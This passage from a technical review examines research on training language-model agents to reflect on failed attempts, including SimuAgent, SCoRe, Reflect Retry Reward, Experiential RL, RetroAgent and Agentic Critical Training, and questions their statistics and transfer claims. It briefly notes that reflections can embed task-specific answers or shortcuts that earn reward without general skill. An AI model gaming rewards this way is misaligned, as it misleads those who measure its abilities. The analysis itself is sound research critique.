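where p is the share of right answers. For SimuBench this is 1.3 points. The gain is 2.3 times as large, a little above the usual threshold of about 2, so the choice of test tasks probably doesn't explain it.

Training adds another source of chance, because two runs of the same method with different random seeds end at different scores. With the spread measured in *What Broke & Why*, it takes about 16 runs of each method to establish a 5-point gain and about 100 to establish a 2-point gain. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the gain, so a 3-point gain would need more than 40. SimuAgent's scores may vary less between runs, but Liang and Zhao show repeated runs only for their GSM8K training curves, with six seeds, and give no error bars for the SimuBench scores.

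The results by task type fit poorly with the idea that structured feedback makes reflection work. The gain was 6.09 points on questions, 2.69 on building and 0.45 on editing. The published averages imply a test set of roughly 500 questions, 360 building tasks and 540 editing tasks, so questions account for about 70% of the overall gain. They are also the only type whose gain is clearly larger than its standard error. Yet the wiring checks and simulator errors come from building and editing, whereas a question usually has one short answer that is right or wrong. The reflection prompt included the reference answer for all three types, which may have mattered more than the simulator did.

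SimuBench's scoring is a further complication. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SimuVerity*, point out that it relies mainly on whether a Simulink model is complete, runs and resembles a reference model. They built a stricter benchmark of 101 Simulink tasks that uses simulations to test each model against its engineering requirements. Engineers then compared 95 models built by Claude Opus 4.8 with the references. Of the 39 that closely followed the reference design, seven scored zero, and half of the 24 best models had a partly or entirely different design. Still, the models closest to the reference scored higher on average than the most different ones (52.13 against 42.37).

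In SimuAgent, resembling the reference earns part of the training reward, the reflections describe differences from the reference, and resemblance also raises the test score. Some of the 3.05 points may therefore come from learning how the reference writers prefer to build things, which would be less useful elsewhere.

### From Simulink to Modelica and PSCAD

The clearest test of transfer in Liang and Zhao uses two other modelling programs. Modelica is a language that describes physical systems through equations, and PSCAD simulates electrical networks. The agent trained only on SimuBench and then worked on tasks for these two without any further training:

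| Test | Untrained | GRPO | ReGRPO | Total gain | Part due to reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimuBench | 25.29% | 48.84% | 51.89% | 26.60 points | 3.05 points (11%) |
| Modelica | 28.34% | 31.96% | 33.84% | 5.50 points | 1.88 points (34%) |
| PSCAD | 27.67% | 31.21% | 33.04% | 5.37 points | 1.83 points (34%) |

About a third of the gain on the new platforms came with reflection, and the rest came from reinforcement learning without it. Most of what the agent had learned about Simulink did not carry over. Plain GRPO gained 23.55 points on SimuBench and 3.62 on Modelica, so about 15% of its benefit carried over, compared with 62% of the extra benefit from reflection.

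If those figures are reliable, they are the best evidence in the paper that reflection helps transfer. A plausible reason is that much of what plain GRPO teaches is specific to Simulink, such as the names of its blocks, while a reflection tends to describe a mistake in more general terms, such as a skipped step. Liang and Zhao do not publish the reflections in a form that would let readers check this.

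The gain of 1.88 points is small, however, and the paper doesn't give the number of test tasks for either platform. By Wang's rule, a test would need about 2,400 tasks for a difference of that size to reach the usual threshold, which is more than SimuBench has in its own test set.

The results on the two platforms also shouldn't count as two independent confirmations. Liang and Zhao report five scores for each platform, including two after extra training, and every PSCAD score is between 97.63% and 97.65% of the corresponding Modelica score. Separate sets of tasks would normally give more uneven results. The paper doesn't comment on the pattern, and explaining it would require the scores for individual tasks.

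Even taken at face value, the result shows transfer over a modest distance. The agent kept the same dictionary format, style of tool use and general procedure. Liang and Zhao attribute the transfer to the dictionary, which can represent all three kinds of model as a similar network of parts. They still had to supply a list of components and a set of tools for each new program. In the terms used for the other experiments, this is a new benchmark within the same domain.

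A small amount of training on the new platform helped far more than the Simulink training had. The ReGRPO model, which was trained with reflection, rose from 33.84% to 44.54% with 607 Modelica examples and from 33.04% to 43.49% with 730 PSCAD examples. The GRPO model improved by almost the same amount. ReGRPO's lead over GRPO was 1.88 points before the Modelica training and 1.92 after it, so reflection gave the agent a slightly better start without teaching it to learn a new platform faster.

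### The gains in code, mathematics and general reasoning

Liang and Zhao describe the improvements on general benchmarks in two different units. They give the gains in reasoning and mathematics as differences between two percentages, such as 0.83 for MMLU, but the gains in code as relative increases, 5.9% for HumanEval and 4.5% for MBPP. Here is the whole comparison in percentage points, with the share of GRPO's remaining errors that ReGRPO removed:

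| Test | GRPO | ReGRPO | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.31% | 78.14% | 0.83 | 3.7% |
| BBH | 74.04% | 74.73% | 0.69 | 2.7% |
| GSM8K | 92.40% | 93.30% | 0.90 | 11.8% |
| MATH | 53.18% | 53.91% | 0.73 | 1.6% |
| HumanEval | 58.45% | 61.89% | 3.44 | 8.3% |
| MBPP | 76.38% | 79.83% | 3.45 | 14.6% |
| Modelica | 31.96% | 33.84% | 1.88 | 2.8% |
| PSCAD | 31.21% | 33.04% | 1.83 | 2.7% |
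| Modelica, with extra training | 42.62% | 44.54% | 1.92 | 3.3% |
| PSCAD, with extra training | 41.61% | 43.49% | 1.88 | 3.2% |

The gains in code are about four times those in reasoning and mathematics when measured in points, but the order changes when they are measured by the share of errors removed. By that measure, GSM8K, which had little room for improvement, comes ahead of HumanEval, and the two engineering platforms, which most resemble the training tasks, are level with BBH's reasoning puzzles.

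The relative gains also match across several tests. They are 5.9% for HumanEval, Modelica and PSCAD, and 4.5% for MBPP and for both platforms after extra training. As with the PSCAD scores, such close agreement between unrelated tests is unusual and is a reason not to put much weight on the exact size of any one gain.

It is also unclear whether the first six rows measure transfer. In the table caption, Liang and Zhao say that the zero-shot Modelica and PSCAD results come from a model trained only on SimuBench. They don't say what the models in the other rows were trained on.

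The six rows may come from models trained separately for each subject. The paper introduces the results as evidence that ReGRPO works on diverse tasks, and uses the word "transfer" for the other modelling platforms. It also reports a separate experiment with training on GSM8K, in which ReGRPO learned faster than GRPO but finished with a similar reward. If the models were trained separately, the six rows show that the method can be useful in several subjects, but not that training on one subject helps with another.

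It may instead be that the Simulink model was used for all the tests. The table's title refers to generalisation across environments, and the paper describes no training data for MMLU or BBH. The six rows would then test far transfer. But all the models would have received the same Simulink feedback, so its structure could not explain why code gained more than mathematics, and the reason would have to be in the tests. For example, the agent's editing of a dictionary is more like writing Python functions than solving equations.

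To support their conclusion about structured feedback, Liang and Zhao needed to give the agent better and worse feedback on the same tasks, which they never did. If training differed between subjects, the difficulty, the length of the answers and the room for improvement varied along with the kind of feedback. If training was the same for every subject, the feedback didn't vary.

#### Six problems on HumanEval

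The result most favourable to the conclusion is a gain of 3.44 points on HumanEval, a small benchmark of 164 problems, so the gain amounts to between five and six problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains that the problems were written by hand because models' training data already contained solutions to many public problems.

At 60% accuracy, the standard error of a score on 164 problems is 3.8 points, which is larger than the gain. Using HumanEval as an example, Wang calculates that the difference between two models must reach 11 points to pass the usual significance test if the scores are treated as unrelated, 8 if the models are compared problem by problem, and 2 to 4 if each model also attempts every problem many times and the results are averaged.

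Liang and Zhao may have averaged over several attempts at each problem. Their scores of 58.45% and 61.89% correspond to 95.9 and 101.5 problems, and a single attempt at each would have given whole numbers. They don't state how many attempts they made or compare the models problem by problem. At best, the gain is close to the limit of what this benchmark can detect.

The evidence from MBPP is stronger. The standard error is roughly 1.3 points with about a thousand problems and 1.9 with 500, so a gain of 3.45 points is around two standard errors or more. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so even a gain of 0.83 points is more than twice the standard error. These calculations leave out variation between training runs, which affects large benchmarks as much as small ones.

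#### An unexplained starting point

Liang and Zhao give no scores for the untrained model on the six general benchmarks, so we can't calculate reflection's share of the total gain on them, although we can for Modelica. The closest substitute is the scores published by Qwen, the Alibaba team that made the model. Qwen released both a base model, trained only to continue text, and an Instruct version, trained further to follow instructions. Liang and Zhao state that they used the Instruct version in all their experiments.

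| Test | Qwen's score, base | Qwen's score, Instruct | After GRPO | After ReGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.4% | 91.6% | 92.40% | 93.30% |
| MATH | 49.8% | 75.5% | 53.18% | 53.91% |
| HumanEval | 57.9% | 84.8% | 58.45% | 61.89% |
| MBPP | 74.9% | 79.2% | 76.38% | 79.83% |

On GSM8K and MBPP, the trained models score about as well as the published Instruct model. On HumanEval and MATH, they score more than 20 points below it, close to the base model.

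Training is unlikely to have damaged the model's programming ability. Damage should have lowered scores on both sets of Python problems, but the GRPO model is 26 points below the published score on HumanEval and only 3 below on MBPP. Liang and Zhao may have used the base model for these tests, or prompts and scoring rules that differ from Qwen's. Such differences can change a benchmark score substantially without any change in ability.

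This matters because the gap is about seven times the size of the gain. A model that fails many problems because of how it formats its answers could pass six of them by formatting its answers better. The HumanEval result would then reflect better formatting, and an ordinary Instruct model with a suitable prompt would still do much better than either trained model. Ordinary reinforcement learning can also raise scores in code and mathematics, and we can't tell how much of that happened here without the untrained model's score on the same test.

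### Feedback in other engineering work

Many other projects have found that outside checks help language models with engineering models. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) cites a result for programs that run on industrial machinery controllers, where a syntax checker, a compiler and a tool that verifies a program's logic together raised the share of successful programs from 47% to 72%. It also reports that execution, simulation or geometric checks helped in similar ways in computer-aided design, Modelica and optimisation.

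For Modelica, *ModiGen* (2025) combines fine-tuning with retrieval of relevant structures and repeated revision in response to feedback. Together, these improved the rate at which models simulate successfully by up to 22.86%, and the rate at which they also behave correctly by up to 18.65%, but the figures don't measure revision's contribution separately. *Tool-Augmented Agent for Closed-loop Optimization, Simulation, and Modeling Orchestration* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to SimuAgent's approach. It uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to design a part, run an engineering simulation on it, read the results and revise the geometry.

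An experiment in *SimuVerity* does what SimuAgent's experiments did not, and varies the feedback while keeping the tasks the same. General coding agents can now work directly in Simulink, partly thanks to MathWorks' *Simulink Agentic Toolkit*, which the program's maker released in April 2026. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 similar tools and chose ten tasks, one from each engineering field, on which it had done well. They then took away its ability to run simulations but let it keep the tools for building, inspecting and compiling a model. Each task had three runs in each condition:

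| Condition | Delivered a model | Model ran | Met basic requirements | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With simulation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78.46 |
| Without simulation | 53.33% | 33.33% | 13.33% | 7.88 |

The score fell on all ten tasks. The drop is probably exaggerated, because Zhang and colleagues picked tasks on which the agent had succeeded with simulation, and a model that misses the basic requirements scores zero however good the rest of it is. The agent delivered no model in nearly half of the runs without simulation, which suggests that the restriction disrupted how it worked as well as depriving it of a diagnosis. Still, the drop is far larger than any gain from reflection in SimuAgent.

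This effect comes from feedback during the task, on a model with no special training in reflection. It supports the view that agents need outside checks to do this work well. Testing whether reflection trained on such checks carries over better than reflection trained on poorer feedback would take a separate experiment, with the same design applied to training. Three groups of models would train on Simulink tasks, with reflections based on the reference answer in the first group, simulator errors in the second, and only a pass or fail result in the third. All three, along with a plain GRPO model and the untrained model, would then take the same tests in code and mathematics.

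Simulator errors also give incomplete feedback. On the full set of 101 tasks, GPT-5.5 produced a Simulink model that ran in 94.72% of attempts, but its overall score was 41.72, while the reference models averaged 96.01. Most of its shortcomings were in models that ran without an error, so there would have been no error messages to reflect on.

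## Rewarding the reflection itself: Reflect, Retry, Reward and its successors

SimuAgent's training rewards only the agent's attempts, and the reflections just help it make better ones. Other researchers have rewarded revision more directly, first the corrected answer (2024) and then the reflection that leads to it (2025). This kind of training seems the most likely to teach a reflection skill that carries over to other tasks, but few of the experiments have tested whether it does.

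### Rewarding the correction: SCoRe

In SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), a 2024 method from Kumar and colleagues, the model answers a problem, reads an instruction saying that its solution might contain an error, and answers again. A checker scores both answers during training. At test time, the model must judge without the checker whether its first answer was right.

A model rewarded for a correct second answer can earn the reward by answering well the first time and repeating itself. SCoRe addresses this in two stages. In the first stage, the model learns to improve its second answer while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model, so the improvement has to come from revising. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, with a bonus when the second improves on the first. The model also trains on its own current mistakes, which avoids the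 mismatch that limited SFT on stored mistakes.

On MATH, SCoRe improved the change in score from the first answer to the second by 15.6 points. The original Gemini model lost 11.2 points when it revised its answers, and the trained model gained only about 4.4, so most of the improvement came from no longer making answers worse. For code, the model was trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval, where the same measure improved by 9.1 points. HumanEval was a new benchmark for the model, but both benchmarks consist of short Python problems.

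*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) also finds that RL generalizes better than SFT, in a simpler setting. Models were trained to multiply four-digit numbers by five-digit numbers, then tested on multiplying three-digit numbers by increasingly long ones. When the longer number had six digits, the RL model got 90% right, a model fine-tuned on worked solutions that included reflection got 49%, and one fine-tuned on solutions without reflection got 2%. Including reflection in the training text helped at six digits, but at nine digits the model fine-tuned on it got 0%, compared with 34% for the RL model.

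### How Reflect, Retry, Reward works

Bensal and colleagues rewarded the model's reflection rather than its answer. One of their two tasks is Countdown, in which the model must combine a list of numbers into an equation that equals a target. In one puzzle the numbers are 4, 73, 4 and 23, the target is 76, and each number must appear exactly once.

Suppose the model answers 4 × (23 − 4). This equals the target of 76 but leaves out 73, so the checker rejects it. The model is then told only that its answer was wrong and asked for a short explanation that will help it do better. It writes several reflections on this failure and retries after each one. A reflection that points out the unused number might lead to (4 × 23 − 73) × 4, which is correct. GRPO then makes that reflection more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely. It sets the advantage of all other tokens to zero, including those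 in the correct equation.

Bensal and colleagues reason that rewarding the reflection instead of the equation should make the model better at diagnosing failures in general, not just at solving Countdown puzzles. The argument has a gap, because a reflection can contain the answer. Since the model retries the same puzzle, a reflection that spelled out (4 × 23 − 73) × 4 would earn the same reward as general advice about checking the rules.

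Shi and colleagues encountered a version of this problem with Experiential Reinforcement Learning. When their model reflected on every attempt, including successful ones, it sometimes wrote shortcuts that worked only for the current task, so they limited reflection to attempts that fell short. Shalev and colleagues instead prompt their reflector to write instructions for future tasks.

### Gains on function calls and equations

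The other training task was function calling, in which the model reads a request and a list of software tools, then must choose the right tool and fill in its inputs exactly as in the reference answer. For both tasks, Bensal and colleagues collected each model's failures and trained it on those. The test sets had 12,000 function calls and 15,000 Countdown puzzles, so the choice of test items adds less than half a percentage point of standard error to each score.

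The last column of the table gives the share of failed first attempts that the retry corrected, before and after training. These shares are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | First try, untrained | After retry, untrained | First try, trained | After retry, trained | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Function calling** | | | | | |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 32.6% | 34.8% | 48.6% | 52.9% | 3% → 8% |
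| Qwen2 7B | 66.4% | 69.4% | 72.2% | 77.3% | 9% → 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.9% | 70.9% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 17% → 20% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 47.5% | 50.2% | 52.9% | 56.0% | 5% → 7% |
| **Countdown** | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.0% | 10.2% | 34.9% | 45.0% | 4% → 16% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 18.8% | 29.0% | 33.9% | 47.3% | 13% → 20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.7% | 38.0% | 41.6% | 50.3% | 9% → 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 4.6% | 8.8% | 17.8% | 2% → 10% |
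| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.1% | 3.0% | 8.8% | 13.8% | 1% → 5% |
| Palmyra 1.7B | 26.8% | 31.8% | 33.3% | 38.6% | 7% → 8% |

Reflect, Retry, Reward reports headline gains of 18.1 points in function calling and 34.7 in Countdown, both for the smallest Qwen models and both measured after the retry. The average gains after the retry are 9.0 and 16.0 points. First-try scores rose by 7.8 and 12.3 points, so most of the average improvement was present before the models reflected. Although the training rewarded only reflections, its main effect was that models needed to reflect less often.

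The repair rate also rose in all ten cases. Better reflection would raise it, but a model that has become better at Countdown will also repair more failures just by trying again, and Bensal and colleagues did not test retries without a reflection. They also did not train a model with ordinary GRPO on the same tasks, so we can't tell how much of the first-try gain depended on reflection.

The table leaves out the models that the method didn't help. Llama 3.2 3B could not learn to correct its function calls, Phi-3.5-mini struggled with equations, and models of around a billion parameters or fewer were too weak at both answering and reflecting. Bensal and colleagues conclude that a model needs some basic ability at the task before this training can help.

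### No loss elsewhere, but no gain either

Bensal and colleagues also ran the trained models on four general benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. These are the average changes, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Four function-calling models | Six Countdown models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | −0.25 | −0.07 |
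| GSM8K | −0.13 | −0.85 |
| HellaSwag | −0.03 | +0.13 |
| MATH | −0.20 | −0.33 |

The purpose was to check for catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns a new task. The results show little sign of it. Of the 40 individual scores, 23 fell, ten rose and seven stayed the same, but nearly all the changes were under one point.

The result is evidence against transfer. The six Countdown models practised arithmetic on thousands of puzzles and ended up slightly worse at arithmetic word problems. Qwen2.5 7B gained 9.9 points on its first try at Countdown but lost 2.1 on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH. Bensal and colleagues suggest that the first-try gains came from better general reasoning, but that should have raised mathematics scores too. The models more likely learned the demands of each task, such as using every number or matching the required format of a function call.

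In a post for Writer, the company where they did the work, Bensal and colleagues go further and call self-reflection a "meta-skill" that broadly improves reasoning. They base this claim on the same benchmarks, which show only that the models kept their old abilities.

The benchmarks could not have shown better reflection, since the models answered each question only once. A direct test of transfer would have been easy to set up, because Llama 3.1 8B was trained separately on function calls and Countdown puzzles. Each version could have reflected on failed attempts at the other task. The paper leaves generalisation across tasks to future work.

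### Acting as if it had already reflected

Experiential Reinforcement Learning does not use reflection at test time. Its supervised fine-tuning step, which Shi and colleagues call internalisation, trains the model to produce its successful second attempts without the reflection that led to them.

They report reward gains of up to 81 percentage points in Sokoban, 27 in FrozenLake (where the agent crosses a grid without falling into holes), and 11 in HotpotQA, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best Sokoban score was more than 14 times that of ordinary RL. HotpotQA gives credit for partly correct answers, so the gain there is not purely in accuracy.

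Shi and colleagues also trained a version that made two attempts but wrote no reflection. For the second attempt, they gave it the full record of the first and a general instruction to do better.

| Model and task | Ordinary RL | Two attempts, no reflection | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
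| Olmo 3 7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Olmo 3 7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Olmo 3 7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

In the most striking case, retrying with the record in view and internalising the successes produced 53 of the 81 points without any written reflection. Reflection added the other 28. It improved the result in all six rows, so this is better evidence for reflection than Bensal and colleagues have, at least on the task used in training.

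The environments gave different kinds of feedback. After every move in Sokoban, the agent received a message saying whether the move had changed anything, been blocked or solved the puzzle. FrozenLake's messages reported falls and moves that had no effect. Such messages are reliable and often identify the bad move. In HotpotQA, the agent had only its search results and a score based on the reference answer. The gains were larger in the two games, where feedback was more structured, but the agent also had to discover the games' rules. Shi and colleagues attribute the larger gains to those hidden rules and the need to plan ahead.

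Hidden rules also limit what could carry over. The boards use letters as symbols, and the reflection prompt for the games asks for a rulebook that explains them. In FrozenLake, B is the goal and C is a hole, while in Sokoban, B is a box and C is the goal. A model that learned to avoid C in FrozenLake would start Sokoban with a harmful habit. Each game's test used 100 new boards from the same generator as the training boards, all with a limit of eight moves, so the tests did not expose the models to this problem.

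Light and colleagues adapted the method to software repair, where it worked much less well. On SWE-bench Verified it added only 1.4 points, compared with 3.8 for GRPO. They suspect the problem is the internalisation step, which trains the model to imitate, without a hint, an attempt it made with one. *SRPO* (2026) avoids direct imitation. The model makes an attempt without a reflection, and a copy of the model with a reflection in its prompt then scores each token of that attempt.

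### Rewarding accurate reflections: RetroAgent

A reflection can also earn a reward for being accurate. In the system of Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, the agent reviews each attempt and writes a prediction of whether it succeeded, an estimate of how much of the task it completed, and a lesson for similar tasks. The estimate can earn the attempt an extra reward:

extra reward = max(0, estimated progress − best earlier success rate on this task).

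If the agent's best success rate on a shopping task is 0.25 and it judges a failed attempt to be 60% complete, the attempt earns an extra reward of 0.35. This gives RL a training signal when every attempt fails. The lessons go into a memory, and half of the training attempts receive lessons from it.

One version of RetroAgent also trains the reflections, rewarding them when they correctly predict success or failure. The formula multiplies this reward by the task reward, so if a failed task earns zero, correctly recognising the failure also earns zero. The reward does not directly measure whether a reflection's lesson helps.

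With Qwen2.5 7B, this version beat GRPO by 18.3 points in ALFWorld, 15.4 in WebShop, 27.1 in Sokoban and 8.9 in the puzzle game MineSweeper. Training the reflections accounted for 0.3 to 5.7 of those points, and the rest of the gain appeared even when the reflections were untrained. With Llama 3.1 8B, training the reflections helped in WebShop and MineSweeper but hurt in ALFWorld and Sokoban, where success fell from 39.1% to 24.5%.

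The comparison with GRPO also overstates what reflection contributed. RetroAgent discounts rewards over the steps of an attempt, a standard RL technique unrelated to reflection. In WebShop, adding discounting alone raised GRPO from 66.9% to 74.7%, about half of RetroAgent's advantage. RetroAgent scored 77.1% without its stored lessons at test time, only 2.4 points above GRPO with discounting. It scored 82.3% with them, so most of the benefit of reflection in WebShop came from the stored lessons rather than the trained weights.

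Zhang and colleagues also tested RetroAgent under conditions that differed from training. In a test they call out of distribution, it solved 92.9% of ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar rooms on its first attempt. It also outperformed the other methods when MineSweeper boards had up to five mines instead of the three used in training. Both tests used new instances of a familiar task rather than moving an agent from one environment to another.

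Their training curves show that an agent can get better at a task without getting better at judging its own work. In the version with untrained reflections, the agent's predictions of success became less accurate as it improved. *R³L* (2026) also reports that the ability to reflect degrades in some reflect-and-retry methods, and adds SFT on verified corrections to preserve it.

*RE-Searcher* (2025) provides more direct evidence that rewarding accurate reflection can help beyond the training data, though only on new benchmarks within question answering. Its search agent judges whether its results match what it was looking for, and a second model grades that judgement. Without a reward for this step, the judgements stayed close to random, and scores were lower on question sets both inside and outside the training data. The difference reached 6.9 points on Bamboogle, a small set of questions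 that need several facts.

### Training on the explanation alone

Light and colleagues use neither a reward nor a retry. Their method, Retrospection-Only Fine-Tuning, trains the model to reproduce its own explanations of past attempts. They compared it with several alternatives, all starting from Qwen3.5-4B and tested on SWE-bench Verified:

| What the model trained on | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 44.2% |
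| Reflections and successful retries (Experiential Reinforcement Learning) | 45.6% |
| Critiques by a stronger model | 46.0% |
| Its own critiques with successful revisions | 46.8% |
| Its own attempts, right or wrong, without reflection | 47.0% |
| Scored attempts (GRPO) | 48.0% |
| Its own explanations only | 49.2% |

The fifth row is a control in which the model learned to imitate its own unfiltered attempts, including failures. Its score rose by 2.8 points, more than half the gain from explanations. With 500 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the order of the methods is uncertain.

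The test farthest from the training tasks used SWE-bench Pro, which has longer repository tasks that often need changes to several files. The untrained model solved 23.9% of them, and the model trained with GRPO solved 25.3%. The model trained on explanations solved 29.0% according to the body of the paper, but the abstract reports 26.8% for a version without a verifier. Its lead over GRPO is therefore between 1.5 and 3.7 points.

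Light and colleagues also found that, after one update, the model's predictions had shifted more in its reasoning than in its tool calls, and more when it was reading and searching files than when it was editing them. Habits of reasoning and looking things up are more likely to be useful elsewhere than particular edits, so the training could plausibly transfer more widely. However, all the experiments were in software engineering, and Light and colleagues call for studies in other domains.

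Transfer can also be tested on tasks less similar to the training task. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained to learn from a textbook while working on mathematical proofs. After training, it scored 1.7 points higher than the original model on BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark, and 2.3 points higher on CL-bench, which tests learning from material in the prompt. Learning from a textbook is a different skill from reflecting on failures, but the result suggests that gains on distant tasks can be this small, and that detecting them takes a large test.

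Among the five main methods here, only Reflect, Retry, Reward was tested outside the domain it trained on:

| Method | Feedback in training | Reflection at test time? | Farthest transfer tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe (Kumar and colleagues) | Right or wrong | Revises once, with no feedback | MBPP to HumanEval | Change between answers improved by 9.1 points |
| Reflect, Retry, Reward (Bensal and colleagues) | Pass or fail | Optional, and needs a checker | Function calls or equations to general knowledge, common sense and mathematics | No gain and little loss |
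| Experiential Reinforcement Learning (Shi and colleagues) | Messages after each move in games; search results and a score in HotpotQA | No | New instances of the same tasks | Gains of 3 to 81 points over RL |
| RetroAgent (Zhang and colleagues) | Task success and the agent's own progress estimates | Uses stored lessons, but can work without them | Unfamiliar rooms in ALFWorld; more mines in MineSweeper | 92.9% in unfamiliar rooms; ahead of other methods with more mines |
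| Retrospection-Only Fine-Tuning (Light and colleagues) | Test output, with or without the final grade | No | Python repository tasks to SWE-bench Pro | 2.9 to 5.1 points above the untrained model |

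## From household tasks to mathematics and science: Agentic Critical Training

The models that Bensal and colleagues trained to reflect on function calls and equations got no better at general knowledge or mathematics. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between even less similar tasks. They report that a model trained only to choose between actions in ALFWorld's simulated houses then scored slightly higher on competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

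Agentic Critical Training presents its method, ACT, as an alternative to Early Experience, which trains agents to explain why an expert's action was better than their own. Both methods use nearly the same data, namely records of an expert doing a task and the actions the untrained model would have taken instead, but they train the model to learn different things from it.

### Explaining why the expert was right

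Agents usually start with imitation learning, which is SFT on an expert's actions. The training data shows what to do at each step but not what other actions would have led to. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the model propose a few other actions at each step of the expert's record, and they try those actions out. The model then uses the results to explain in writing why the expert's action was better. SFT trains it to produce the explanation and then the expert's action, given only the situation.

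In one of the paper's ALFWorld examples, the agent must put two books on a bed and is standing at a desk that holds three. The expert takes book 3. Examining the desk instead only produces "Nothing happens." The model's explanation is that examining the desk reveals nothing new, while taking a book makes progress and leaves a second one to collect from the same place.

This training needs no reward, which is useful on websites that never confirm whether the agent filled in a form correctly. But the prompt identifies the expert's action and the model has to justify it, so the model never has to work out which action is better. The justification can also be poor. In an example from ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, the agent is testing whether aluminium foil conducts electricity. The model writes that it isn't sure what the circuit is for, but still recommends the expert's next connection.

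Seeing the results of actions seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on explanations of the expert's actions that the model wrote without seeing any alternatives or their results. Its success rate in WebShop was 25.0%, compared with 47.3% for plain imitation and 58.2% for explanations based on results. In ALFWorld, the three rates were 74.2%, 80.5% and 85.2%. These results show that reflections written without seeing outcomes can be worse than none, though only on the tasks used in training. SimuAgent's experiments lacked this kind of comparison.

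#### Tests under changed conditions

On three benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues also tested the trained agents under conditions that differed from training. For ALFWorld, they used the benchmark's own set of unfamiliar settings. For SearchQA, in which the agent answers questions by searching, they trained it on one collection of questions and tested it on three others. BFCLv3, the third version of the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, tests the use of software tools in multi-turn conversations. They trained the agent on 125 basic conversations, then tested it on conversations with a missing tool, a missing detail in the request, or a large amount of irrelevant data.

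The last column of the table shows results for a second method from the same paper. It trains the model first on predicting the result of each action and then on the expert's actions, without reflection. SearchQA scores include partial credit.

| Changed test | Model | Imitation | Reflection | Predicting results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Llama 3.2 3B | 74.2 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.1 | 71.1 | 70.3 |
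| ALFWorld | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3 | 72.7 | 78.1 |
| BFCLv3 | Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3 | 13.8 | 8.9 |
| BFCLv3 | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6 | 8.3 | 12.9 |
| BFCLv3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SearchQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 40.5 | 44.0 | 45.4 |
| SearchQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 47.0 | 51.2 | 49.5 |
| SearchQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.4 | 50.7 | 49.6 |

Reflection beat imitation in all nine rows, by an average of 4.6 points. In SearchQA, it helped more on the unfamiliar collections than on the familiar one (3.7 points versus 1.2). So reflection learned by imitation can carry over, at least to nearby tasks.

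However, training models to predict the results of actions gave an average gain of 4.8 points without any reflection. This method used many more training examples, so the comparison is uneven. Still, much of the benefit may come from seeing what other actions lead to, whether or not the model writes a lesson about it.

The BFCLv3 averages also obscure some losses. In one test, a necessary tool was missing and the agent had to notice that it couldn't yet do what the user asked. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 8.0% of these conversations before training, 1.3% after imitation training and none after reflection training. Qwen2.5 7B also did worse with reflection than with imitation, at 2.7% against 5.3%. The scores move in steps of about 1.3 points, which suggests only around 75 conversations per test, so the differences amount to a few conversations. But this test comes closest to measuring whether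 an agent can recognise its own limits, and reflection training did not reliably help.

### Choosing the better of two actions

To build ACT's training examples, Liu and colleagues sample one action from the untrained model for each step of the expert's record and discard it if it matches the expert's. Otherwise, they show the model both actions in random order, with the task and recent history, but don't tell it which was the expert's. They ask it to think about which is better and write its choice between two tags.

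GRPO scores the answer by these rules:

- 1 for choosing the expert's action.
- 0.1 for a different action that is possible in the current situation.
- 0 for an action that isn't possible.
- −0.5 for leaving out the tags.

WebShop training omits the 0.1 because the agent can type any search it likes.

Take the desk with three books again, and suppose the two options are "take book 3 from desk 1" and "examine desk 1". Liu and colleagues sample eight responses per question for their 8-billion-parameter model. One possible outcome is:

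| Response | Count | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses to take book 3 | 5 | 1 | +0.74 |
| Chooses to examine the desk | 2 | 0.1 | −0.87 |
| Leaves out the tags | 1 | −0.5 | −1.94 |

The mean reward is 0.59 and the standard deviation is 0.56. Training makes the five correct responses more likely, including the reasoning that led to each choice. Nothing scores the reasoning, so a response that gives a bad argument for the right action still gets the full reward.

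The rewards also depend on the expert's action being the better one. If the untrained model had proposed taking book 1, choosing that action would earn only 0.1, even though it would have served the task equally well. Liu and colleagues report that most of the sampled alternatives were recognisably worse. When an alternative wasn't recognisably worse, the model could learn only the expert's habits.

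ACT gives the model less information than Early Experience does. It never executes the alternative action, so the model sees no error message or changed room and gets only a signal about which action the expert took. In the terms used for SimuAgent, ACT has a reference answer and a pass/fail result but no feedback that locates an error.

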